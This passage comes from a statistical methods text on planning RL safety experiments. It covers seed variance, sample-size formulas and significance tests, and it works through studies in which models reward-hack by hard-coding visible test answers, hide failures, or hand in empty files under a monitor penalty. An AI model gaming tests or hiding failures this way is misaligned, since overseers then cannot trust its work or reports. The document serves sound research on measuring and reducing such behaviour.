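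Too little testing can also make agents that perform similarly look different. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained three standard algorithms on ten seeds each in five Atari games and recorded 100 games from every agent. For one algorithm on Seaquest, all ten agents had similar distributions of scores. A researcher who recorded only a few games from each would have seen ten different averages and attributed the differences to the training seed.

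### Seed studies of language models and safety behaviour

In language models, the ability that training targets can vary very little between seeds. *WinDOM* (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to locate buttons and other elements on a screen. Accuracy differed by only 0.4 to 0.9 points across three seeds, depending on the benchmark. Evaluation noise was zero because the model always chose its most likely answer, and three tests of one checkpoint on different GPUs gave the same score. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), repeated tests of fixed checkpoints on 30 contest mathematics problems had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. The paper reports variation of about 0.3 points across three training runs, which it describes as the same order. An experimenter in that position should add test questions before adding training runs.

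Safety behaviour can be far less repeatable than ability, even in the same runs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression that makes a target from four given numbers. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle. The safety endpoint was failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model admits it failed. The model already admitted failures before RL.

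Across 20 retrainings, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34 and 49 per cent, while the disclosure rate ranged from 26 to 90 per cent and had a standard deviation 3.9 times as large. Disclosure averaged 63 per cent, compared with 68 per cent before RL, with ten runs above the starting model and ten below. A researcher with only one run could have concluded that RL makes models more honest about failure or much less honest, depending on the run. If disclosure rates were roughly normally distributed across runs, a range this wide over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 17 points. The difference between two arms of three runs each would then have a standard error of about 14 points.

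Feng and colleagues found the same contrast in a second 1-billion-parameter model, where disclosure ranged from 7 to 90 per cent across runs. In a 32-billion-parameter model, both disclosure and the share of puzzles solved varied widely over eight runs. They traced the instability to how tightly training specifies a behaviour. When the training examples contained "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to say it, the phrase's frequency after RL ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of RL. Training leaves many safety behaviours similarly underspecified, because the reward does not depend on them.

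An intervention can also change the spread between runs. Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed, well-formed answers, and disclosure became much more consistent across 20 pairs of runs, though the penalty somewhat reduced task performance in models of this size. Comparing only the means would miss the gain in consistency.

Most other seed studies of safety behaviour use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so they support conclusions about RL only by analogy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The share varied most for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through the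 data, from 73 to 82 per cent across seeds. Random sampling of answers contributed to that spread, but by itself it would typically make five scores on 440 prompts span at most about 5 points. The seed therefore probably mattered too, although the most extreme of many cases can exceed the typical span by chance. The main conclusion held because fine-tuning raised harmfulness well above the original model's level on every seed, but a five-point difference between two mitigations would be much less secure.

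The seed test in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also used supervised training, and it measured accuracy rather than safety. Three runs of one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was wider than any effect of data or recipe that the project had measured. One of its data comparisons had found that a carefully selected training set did no better than a random one of the same size. One recipe effect, of 6.9 points, remained credible because the project had estimated it over 15 separately trained arms. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variance itself, as the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Other properties, including the language in which the model reasoned, hardly changed across the same seeds, so capability was much noisier than behaviour in this test. Researchers therefore have to estimate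 the variance components separately for each endpoint.

The starting model can also add variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data recipes with three seeds each, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. The safety training involved no RL. It combined supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse harmful requests. The data recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the safety-training seed for 19 per cent, all with wide intervals (12 to 70 per cent for the recipe). An experiment that starts every run from the same base model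 samples only the variation from the later training. Its error bars therefore apply only to that base model, and its result may not carry over to another one pretrained in the same way.

Chang and colleagues also found a large interaction between run and test item. After correction for sampling noise, prompt-by-prompt results had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from two pretraining runs on the same data. Two models can therefore fail equally often but on different prompts, so a small test set may make one look safer by chance.

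RL adds another source of variation, since a run may draw a lucky or unlucky batch of training data. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites, and tried to correct three failures. Two corrections combined GRPO with imitation of the right action, and the third used supervised fine-tuning alone. For each correction, they ran every combination of three fresh batches of training data and eight seeds. Evaluation noise was close to zero, and the seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance. The batch accounted for about a fifth or less in the two easier cases and 48 per cent in the hardest, where the agent had to learn to click a particular filter.

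Much of the rest was a residual that Sahu and Pandey attribute to differences between otherwise identical runs. Their grid can't fully establish this, because it has only one training run per combination of batch and seed, so these differences can't be separated from any interaction between the two. But when they retrained one identical configuration, its success rate went from 5 to 86 per cent. When they used subsamples of one batch instead of fresh batches, the measured standard deviation halved, and none of 24 runs failed badly, compared with 3 of 10 with fresh batches.

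A crossed grid separates sources of variation more reliably than varying one factor at a time. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) trained agents on reward functions written by a language model, and first varied the RL seed with one reward function fixed, then the reward function with one seed fixed. Some of the resulting estimates of the RL seed's share of total variance were between 124 and 440 per cent, although a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. A crossed grid, which ran each of five seeds with each of five reward functions, gave valid shares. Whether the seed or the reward function contributed more variance depended on the environment.

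### Variation that remains when the seed is fixed

In Reveron-Fonseca's study, repeating a seed reproduced the final weights bit for bit. On GPUs, rounding often prevents this. The effect on RL has been known since at least 2018, when Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone built a fully deterministic version of the DQN algorithm and trained it on the Atari game Breakout (*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They then introduced one source of randomness at a time, with five runs for each.

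The five deterministic runs gave identical scores throughout. With ordinary, nondeterministic GPU arithmetic and every seed fixed, the standard deviation of the final score was 12 per cent of the mean, compared with 17 per cent when only the exploratory actions varied and 44 per cent when only the initial weights did. Five runs give only rough estimates of these spreads. If scores are normally distributed, an estimate of 12 per cent is compatible with a true value from about 7 to 36 per cent. Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference between the spreads from exploration and from initial weights. Their explanation of the GPU effect is still persuasive. Rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to change a single action, but after that the agents diverged further.

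The other requests a server is handling can change a language model's arithmetic. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), identified changing server load, and hence batch size, as the main reason the same prompt can give different outputs. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software chooses among several fast routines according to batch size, and that two routines computing the same sum may round it differently. Changing only the load on a standard server altered the wording of 790 of 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems and changed the final answer in 33 cases.

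Such differences can substantially change a safety endpoint. Feng and colleagues held the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the software divided each training batch into smaller pieces, which in exact arithmetic would not affect the update. Across six such configurations, failure disclosure ranged from 19 to 85 per cent, almost as widely as across 20 different seeds, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 33 and 46 per cent. In pretraining, too, sharing a seed made runs only slightly more alike. When Chang and colleagues pretrained a model twice more from its original seed, the correlation of prompt-by-prompt results between models from these same-seed runs averaged 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models sharing one pretraining run.

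If researchers train each seed only once, $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ includes the variation that would appear between repeat runs of the same seed, and so does the standard error of the arm's mean. Researchers need to separate this variation when they want to replay a run or rely on shared seeds to correlate the results of two arms. They can measure it by training some seeds twice, or remove it with deterministic software.

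That software slows runs less than it used to. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports throughput losses of about 61.5 per cent for the first routines whose results don't depend on batch size, and about 34 per cent for a later version. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but fix in advance which one is used. Their RL training took at most 1.18 times as long per token as with the standard software, and all 512 sampled answers that they replayed in different batches were identical. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic routines for pretraining, later training and inference, with minimal overhead.

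Such guarantees usually hold for only one hardware set-up. Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same deterministic program on two machines and got two different learning curves. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the dependence on the number of GPUs that share the model by fixing the order of addition across them.

Deterministic software may also change how well training works. The program that generates answers and the one that updates the weights often compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Xin and colleagues made these probabilities identical. In a GRPO test known to be unstable, the standard run's reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44, while the matched run's reached 0.84. There was only one run of each kind, so the test can't show how often matching prevents a collapse.

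A deterministic run isn't necessarily typical of its training method. When Feng and colleagues repeated one configuration five times, the results were identical to the last bit, so the five runs count as one observation for a claim about the method.

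## How many runs an experiment needs

Researchers who know how much their runs vary can calculate, before training anything, how many they need. The calculation is simple, but few teams have a good estimate of the variation. A safety experiment usually also has to show both that the intervention worked and that it did not damage capability.

### The formula for two means

Suppose each arm has $n$ independent runs whose measured scores have standard deviation $\sigma$. (Measured scores include evaluation noise, so $\sigma$ does too.) Each arm's mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the difference between the two means has standard error

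$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

In a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, researchers report an effect if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is $\Delta$, observed differences scatter around $\Delta$ in a bell curve. About 80 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so power is 80 per cent when $\Delta$ is 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. That makes $\Delta$ equal to $(1.96 + 0.84)\,SE$, and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs per arm:

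$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because both arms vary. $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ depends on the significance level $\alpha$ and is 1.96 for 0.05. $z_{1-\beta}$ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80 per cent or 1.28 for 90 per cent. For $\Delta$, the team should use the smallest difference that would change a decision, called the smallest effect of interest. With a significance level of 0.05 and 80 per cent power, the formula comes to about $16(\sigma/\Delta)^2$, so halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of runs needed.

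*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula with a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point effect then takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point effect 44, and a 2-point effect 99. Using a t-test, which accounts for $\sigma$ being an estimate, adds about one run per arm. At $60 a run, roughly what the monitored runs in *Steering RL Training* cost, the 2-point experiment would cost about $12,000 and the 5-point experiment about $1,900.

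### What three, five and ten runs can detect

Most teams start from a budget, so it helps to turn the formula round. With few runs, values from the t distribution with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom replace the two $z$ values:

$$\Delta_{\min} \approx (t_{1-\alpha/2} + t_{1-\beta})\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

For three runs per arm, the t values are 2.776 and 0.941, so the smallest effect the experiment can detect with 80 per cent power is about three standard deviations. The table gives the smallest detectable effect for several budgets, in standard deviations and in percentage points for two values of $\sigma$. The 5-point value is Verma's, and the 17-point value is the approximate spread of failure disclosure across Feng and colleagues' retrainings.

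| Runs per arm | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) | If σ is 5 points | If σ is 17 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 15 | 52 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10 | 34 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 23 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 15 |

Three runs per arm are enough to detect the effect of an intervention that cuts hacking from about 80 per cent to about zero in every run, but far too few to detect a moderate change in a noisy endpoint. Disclosure averaged 63 per cent in Feng and colleagues' experiment, so an intervention could raise it by at most 37 points.

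### Where the standard deviation comes from

The usual source of $\sigma$ is a pilot, a small trial experiment, and small pilots estimate it badly. If $n$ pilot runs have standard deviation $s$ and scores are roughly normal, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $\sigma$ is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\text{ to }\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For five runs these are 11.14 and 0.484, so the interval runs from $0.60s$ to $2.87s$. A pilot that gives 5 points is therefore compatible with anything from 3 to 14.4 points. For a 5-point effect, the required number of runs per arm could be as low as 6 or as high as 130.

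Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, simulated what happens when a researcher relies on such a pilot. With five runs, the estimate was slightly too low on average, and a moderately unlucky pilot underestimated $\sigma$ by 40 per cent. A researcher planning for an effect of 0.9 standard deviations would then have chosen 7 runs per arm instead of the necessary 17, and the experiment would have had slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Colas et al. recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs in the experiment than the calculated number.

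For a language model, 20 pilot runs may cost more than the whole planned experiment. A cheaper precaution is to plan with a deliberately high $\sigma$. After a five-run pilot, $1.56s$ exceeds the true value in 80 per cent of cases, and planning with it raises the number of runs per arm from 16 to 39. If the two arms vary about equally, the team can also pool their pilot runs. With five runs from each arm, the interval narrows to between $0.68s$ and $1.92s$.

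The pilot should not also supply $\Delta$, because a difference observed over five runs is mostly noise when effects are small. Krishnamachari takes only the standard deviation from the pilot and sets $\Delta$ to the smallest improvement that the researcher would care about. In their worked example, Colas and colleagues instead used the difference they observed between five runs each of two versions of DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control. They calculated that ten runs per arm would miss an effect of that size only 19 per cent of the time. That figure applies to a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. With the two-sided test that most papers report, ten runs would miss the effect about 31 per cent of the time, and the researchers would need thirteen.

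A pilot can also measure the wrong quantity. Verma warns that $\sigma$ must be the spread across independent runs, not the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of a finite test set. An example in the same chapter appears to break this rule. Verma claims there that storing model weights in the 4-bit NF4 format instead of 16-bit BF16 reduces the variation in results enough that a claim needs about 7 seeds instead of 56. Those counts follow from an effect of 4.5 points and standard deviations of 0.029 for NF4 and 0.085 for BF16. In the book's appendix, these are spreads over four seeds on 30 contest problems, and the same table gives spreads of 0.032 and 0.041 for base models that had no RL. A base model has no RL seed to vary, so the figures seem to describe repeated tests of fixed weights. They are weak evidence even about evaluation noise, because with four scores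 for each format, the true ratio of the two standard deviations could be anywhere from 0.75 to 11.5.

### Interventions that change the spread

An intervention may stabilise training, as Feng and colleagues' penalty did, or destabilise it. When the two arms have different standard deviations, $\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2$ replaces $2\sigma^2$ in the formula. If the standard deviation is 5 points in the untreated arm and 10 in the treated arm, detecting a 5-point effect takes 40 runs per arm, instead of the 16 needed when both are 5. The most efficient split gives each arm runs in proportion to its standard deviation, which in this example is about 24 untreated and 47 treated runs, nine fewer in total than with equal arms.

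The test must also allow for unequal variances between the arms. Welch's t-test does this by dividing the difference in means by $\sqrt{s_0^2/n_0 + s_1^2/n_1}$ and reducing the degrees of freedom when most of the noise comes from one arm. If an intervention brings cheating to exactly zero in every run, only the untreated arm contributes to the estimate of scatter. With three runs per arm, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval then rises from 2.776 to 4.303.

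Colas and colleagues tested whether Welch's test and the bootstrap keep false positives to the intended 5 per cent. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often each test found a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10 per cent of the time, while Welch's test gave them only slightly above 5 per cent of the time. They also got a false positive when they compared two sets of five runs of identical DDPG code (p = 0.031).

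*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), a follow-up study, evaluated six statistical tests on bell-shaped, skewed and two-humped outcomes. It also used 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3, two other continuous-control algorithms. The bootstrap did worse than the first study had suggested, and its recommended minimum rose from 20 runs to 50. The mean difference between SAC and TD3 was 0.93 standard deviations. Colas and colleagues say this takes 10 to 15 runs per arm to detect, but the formula gives about 20. Their own simulations fit that figure better, since a slightly larger effect took close to 20 runs.

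At the three to ten runs typical of language model experiments, the evidence favours Welch's test over the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues nevertheless recommend the bootstrap for most comparisons because it requires few assumptions, and Krishnamachari does too, except with fewer than about eight runs.

Rank tests, which replace scores by their order, are often used when data are not normal, but they can produce too many false positives here. When both arms had two humps and one had twice the spread, Colas and colleagues found that the Mann–Whitney test gave false positives more than 10 per cent of the time at every sample size. When only one arm was skewed, the false positive rate rose as runs were added. The test checks whether scores in one arm tend to be higher, which can be true even when the medians are equal. An intervention that eliminates a tail of bad runs would produce such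 a pair of arms. Tests of means also gave false positives about 10 per cent of the time, even with many runs, when a bell-shaped arm was compared with a skewed one of twice the spread.

The follow-up also advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm, because the version it used gave too many false positives with fewer than five. The exact reshuffling test from the three-run example avoids this problem, because its false positive rate cannot exceed the stated rate at any sample size when the intervention doesn't change the distribution of outcomes.

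No choice of statistical test makes up for failures that are missing from the sampled runs. In Patterson and colleagues' DQN experiment, about one run in twenty failed badly. All ten sampled runs went well, which is more likely than not at that failure rate, and four kinds of confidence interval missed the true mean as a result. Bootstrap intervals were accurate with about 20 runs. A more cautious interval did contain the mean, but it needed up to 1,000 runs to detect a difference that the bootstrap detected with 30. When an experiment measures only the share of runs that fail, a sample-size calculation for proportions is more suitable.

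### Significant results from small experiments exaggerate

Low power means more than missed effects. It also distorts the effects that researchers do find, because only unusually large estimates pass the threshold.

Suppose an intervention truly lowers cheating by 2 points, $\sigma$ is a known 5 points, and a team trains five models per arm. The standard error is 3.2 points, so the team will report an effect only if the observed difference exceeds 6.2 points, over three times the true effect. About 10 per cent of experiments pass this threshold, and their estimates average 7.6 points in size, nearly four times the true effect. About one in twenty of these significant results has the wrong sign. With 99 runs per arm, 80 per cent of experiments reach significance, and the significant estimates average 2.2 points.

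An exaggerated estimate can also mislead replications. A team that plans around the published 7.6 points would calculate that it needs seven runs per arm, but if the true effect is 2 points, it needs 99. With only seven, the team would probably find no effect, and might conclude that the method fails on its model when the original estimate was too high. Small experiments that happen to succeed are therefore a poor guide to effect size, particularly if teams don't publish null results.

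### Showing that capability is unharmed

Papers on safety interventions often report that capability did not fall significantly. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95 per cent interval extends 11 points either side of the observed difference, so even if the two arms score the same, the intervention could have reduced capability by 11 points. With too few runs, a team could find no significant loss from almost any intervention, including a harmful one.

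A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim that capability is unharmed. Before the experiment, the team states a margin $M$, the largest loss of capability it would accept. It claims that capability is unharmed only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the change lies above $-M$. An equivalence test is stricter and requires the interval to lie between $-M$ and $M$. In Krishnamachari's example, a lightweight scheduler uses 40 per cent less computation, the margin is 2 per cent of latency, and the interval runs from −1.1 to +1.4 per cent, so the claim of equivalence holds. He recommends tying the margin to something substantive, such as a service requirement, because a margin chosen after seeing the data could be made to fit any result.

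If the intervention does not reduce capability, the sample size formula works with the margin $M$ in place of $\Delta$. A 2-point margin with a standard deviation of 5 points then requires 99 runs per arm. If the intervention reduces capability by 1 point, the true loss is only 1 point below the margin, and the requirement rises to 393 runs per arm. The test is more practical when capability varies little between training runs. With a standard deviation of 1 point, six runs per arm are enough for a 2-point margin if there is no true loss.

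### Two endpoints and several interventions

A team that wants to recommend an intervention usually has to pass two tests, one showing that cheating fell and one showing that capability is unharmed. If each test has 80 per cent power and the outcomes are independent, the chance of passing both is 64 per cent. It can be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, depending on how the outcomes are related. Giving each test 90 per cent power guarantees at least 80 per cent overall, but requires about a third more runs.

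Requiring both results does not call for a stricter significance level. If an intervention fails on either endpoint, it will pass the test for that endpoint no more often than the test's stated error rate, so the chance of a false recommendation is no higher than that rate. A stricter level is needed when any one of several results would count as a success. If a team compares five useless interventions with a control at the 0.05 level, and the comparisons are independent, it has a 23 per cent chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.01 here. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation then takes 24 runs per arm instead of 16.

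Since all five comparisons use the same control arm, extra control runs make all of them more precise. Giving the control about 2.2 times as many runs as each intervention ($\sqrt{5}$) reaches the same precision as equal allocation with about an eighth fewer runs in total. Patterson and colleagues suggest asking a narrower question and testing fewer methods. For a large screening study, Krishnamachari recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects and is less strict than Bonferroni. Testing several metrics for one intervention also raises the risk of false positives, as does checking results repeatedly as runs finish, which requires its own thresholds.

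### Tests, intervals and Bayesian estimates

A hypothesis test gives a yes-or-no answer with a known error rate, which suits a decision the team must make anyway, such as whether to add a penalty to the next training run. But it does not show how large the effect is, so Patterson and colleagues prefer a confidence interval for the difference between arms, which shows the effect's size and the uncertainty around it. Krishnamachari would report the effect in natural units first, then the interval, and the p-value last.

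Researchers can also choose the number of runs that will give a confidence interval of a certain width. To estimate a difference to within 2 points either way when $\sigma$ is 5, they need about 50 runs per arm. Detecting a 2-point effect with 80 per cent power takes about twice as many, 99 per arm, because with only 50 the interval will often include zero even when the true effect is 2 points.

A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, a distribution that states which effects were plausible beforehand. The lucky experiment with five runs per arm found a fall of 7.6 points with a standard error of 3.2. If earlier interventions of this kind had effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined estimate weights the observation by $3^2/(3^2 + 3.2^2)$, or about 0.47, which gives 3.6 points, much closer to the true 2. Under the same assumption, the probability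 that the intervention helps at all is about 95 per cent, and the probability that it cuts cheating by more than 5 points is about 26 per cent. A manager deciding whether to pay for the intervention can use these figures more directly than a p-value.

The result depends on the prior, though. With a prior standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate would be 7.4, almost as exaggerated as the raw result, so a team that wanted a large effect could get one by choosing a wide prior. Five runs are too few to settle a disagreement over the prior, but with 99 runs per arm the choice would matter little, because even the narrower prior would shrink the observed effect by only about 5 per cent. For small experiments, a confidence interval with every run's score beside it is the better main result, because readers can then apply their own priors.

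## When each run either fails or does not

The sample size formula for means suits runs that scatter around a typical value. Many safety experiments have no typical value, because some runs learn the bad behaviour and the rest don't. Suppose a share $\pi$ of an arm's runs fail, the failing runs cheat at an average rate $\mu$, and the others never cheat. The arm's mean cheating rate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \pi\mu.$$

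A mean cheating rate of 20 per cent could come from a quarter of the runs cheating on 80 per cent of problems, or from every run cheating on 20 per cent. In the first case, a team can test each finished model and discard the ones that cheat, but in the second there is no clean model to keep. An intervention that halves the mean could have halved either the share of runs that cheat or how often those runs cheat, and a team can't tell which from the mean alone.

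The mean also takes many runs to estimate in the first case. The standard deviation across runs is $\mu\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$, or about 35 points, so detecting a 10-point fall requires about 190 runs per arm.

Patterson and colleagues found such a split among 1,000 DQN agents trained on Mountain Car, a small control task. Most agents scored around −450 and a minority around −250, and the average was about −425. For DQN on a simulated lunar landing task, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that three seeds will most likely include only agents from the group that does well.

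Language models can split in the same way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, only one of which could do the longer sums. The clusters remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so a pass mark had not created them. They didn't use RL, but their way of reporting results also works for RL safety experiments. They plotted the share of runs that succeeded separately from the average score of those runs, which correspond to $\pi$ and $\mu$ in a safety experiment. Only the comparison of $\pi$ uses every run, though. The comparison of $\mu$ uses only the failing runs, and the intervention can affect which runs fail. If it prevents the mildest failures, the remaining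 ones will look worse on average.

### Ten runs with a penalty and ten without

Jiang and colleagues ran an experiment small enough to work through by hand. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems that showed one test in the prompt and hid the others. The reward was 1 for passing the visible test, minus a small deduction for long code, so a model could earn it by hard-coding the expected answer. One arm used only this reward, and the other also subtracted ten times a monitor's estimate that the answer was dishonest. The experiment reproduces an earlier study and does not use HACKTRACE's own monitor. Each arm had ten runs of 120 training steps, with seeds 0 to 9.

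The researchers tested each finished model on 60 problems and measured the gap between the percentage where it passed the visible test and the percentage where it passed every test. They classed a run as collapsed if the model passed the visible test on fewer than 5 per cent of problems, as hacking if the gap exceeded 30 points, and as "alive and honest" otherwise. The table gives each run's gap in percentage points and its end state.

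| Seed | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97, hacking | 17, honest |
| 1 | 0, collapsed | 18, honest |
| 2 | 95, hacking | 10, honest |
| 3 | 92, hacking | 8, honest |
| 4 | 97, hacking | 0, collapsed |
| 5 | 0, collapsed | 33, hacking |
| 6 | 98, hacking | 10, honest |
| 7 | 98, hacking | 85, hacking |
| 8 | 88, hacking | 10, honest |
| 9 | 8, honest | 25, honest |

Seven of the ten runs without the penalty hacked, compared with two of the ten with it. Fisher's exact test is the reshuffling test applied to yes-or-no outcomes. Nine of the 20 runs hacked, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20. In 5,860 of these, at least seven of the nine are runs without the penalty. Doubling this to include equally extreme results in the other direction gives a p-value of 11,720/167,960, or 0.07.

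McNemar's test uses the pairing by seed. It ignores the three seeds on which both runs hacked or neither did, because they don't favour either arm. Only the untreated run hacked on six of the remaining seven seeds, and only the treated run hacked on the other. If the penalty had no effect, each of these seven pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one would be 16/128, or about 0.13. Pairing therefore weakened the result, and these ten pairs provide no evidence that sharing a seed made the two outcomes more alike.

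Other reasonable choices of endpoint give quite different results. The p-values below are calculations from the same 20 runs.

| Endpoint | Without penalty | With penalty | Fisher | McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Alive and honest | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hacking, collapsed runs dropped | 7 of 8 | 2 of 9 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Hacking, with a cut-off of 35 points instead of 30 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

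A team that chose among these analyses after seeing the data could report either a significant effect or none, so it should fix the endpoint, the cut-off and the test in advance. The last row differs from the first only because of seed 5, where the treated run's gap was 20 problems out of 60. With a gap of 18, that run would have counted as honest. Sampling error from 60 problems is about 6 points, so testing the model on more problems could have shown which side of the cut-off it falls on, without further training.

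### What to do with collapsed runs

The team also has to decide beforehand how to count collapsed runs. Counting them as "not hacking" makes an intervention look successful when it has broken the model. Jiang and colleagues adopted three end states because, in another configuration, an untreated arm had collapsed and was scored as honest on the gap alone. Dropping collapsed runs is no better, because the remaining runs are not comparable if the intervention affects which runs collapse. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking if either its answers exploit the loophole more often than they are correct or its share of correct answers falls below half the starting model's.

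"Alive and honest" is the better primary endpoint for deciding whether to use an intervention, with all three counts reported beside it. The label can still overstate how well a run did. The one untreated run that received it passed the visible test on five problems but solved none of them.

Jiang and colleagues' longer experiments show how much the treatment of collapse can matter. They continued ten pairs of runs of an 8-billion-parameter model to step 360, with a penalty based on HACKTRACE's monitor in one arm and on a rival monitor in the other. No run in either arm had a cheating solution that passed the final test. But under the rival penalty, nine of the ten models handed in an empty file on at least 88 per cent of attempts, compared with one of the ten under HACKTRACE's penalty. On cheating alone, the two arms would have looked equally good. (A refitted version of the rival monitor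 largely avoided the problem.)

### Sixteen pairs of runs

Their main comparisons used up to 16 seeds per arm, again with two penalties based on different monitors. The endpoint was the share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests on 60 held-out problems, averaged over checkpoints from steps 20 to 120. With a strong penalty (weight 10) and monitors trained on the same labels, cheating was 1.5 per cent under HACKTRACE's penalty and 3.9 per cent under the other. The paired difference was 2.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 4.3). Honest solutions made up 30.8 and 32.8 per cent of attempts, respectively.

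Sixteen pairs were far less informative when the penalty was weak. The training set in these experiments also contained problems whose visible tests were wrong, so no honest solution could pass. At a penalty weight of 1, cheating averaged 29.8 per cent with HACKTRACE's penalty and 38.8 per cent with the comparison, and the interval for the difference ran from 36 points lower with HACKTRACE's penalty to 18 points higher. At a weight of 0.5, cheating was higher with HACKTRACE's penalty, at 81.3 per cent against 52.5, and the interval for the difference ran from 8 to 50 points.

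The interval at a penalty weight of 1 is about 15 times as wide as the one at a weight of 10, although both come from 16 pairs of runs. The wider interval implies that the differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 55 points, as one would expect if some runs cheated nearly all the time and others hardly at all. With that much variation, detecting a 20-point difference would take about 60 pairs. Someone who used a pilot with a strong penalty to plan a study of a weak one would therefore badly underestimate the number of runs needed.

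### Runs needed to compare two failure rates

When the endpoint is the share of failing runs, the planned failure rates themselves determine the variance, so no separate estimate of $\sigma$ is needed. With failure probabilities $p_0$ without the intervention and $p_1$ with it, the number of runs per arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}.$$

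The table gives results for a significance level of 0.05 and 80 per cent power. The formula approximates the counts with a bell curve, which is optimistic for small experiments, so the last column applies a standard correction for Fisher's test.

| Failing runs without the intervention | Failing runs with it | Runs per arm | Runs per arm, corrected for Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 12 | 19 |
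| 30% | 10% | 59 | 72 |
| 5% | 1% | 282 | 333 |

The correction matters most in the first row. With 12 runs per arm, Fisher's test would detect a fall from 70 to 20 per cent only about 61 per cent of the time. With ten per arm, as in Jiang and colleagues' small experiment, it would do so 43 per cent of the time. Their p-value of 0.07 is therefore unsurprising, even if the penalty works as well as it appeared to.

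Fisher's test also needs large differences to reach significance. With five runs per arm, the arms must differ by at least four failing runs. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, ten of ten runs hacked on hard problems and six of ten on easier ones, but even that difference gives a p-value of 0.09.

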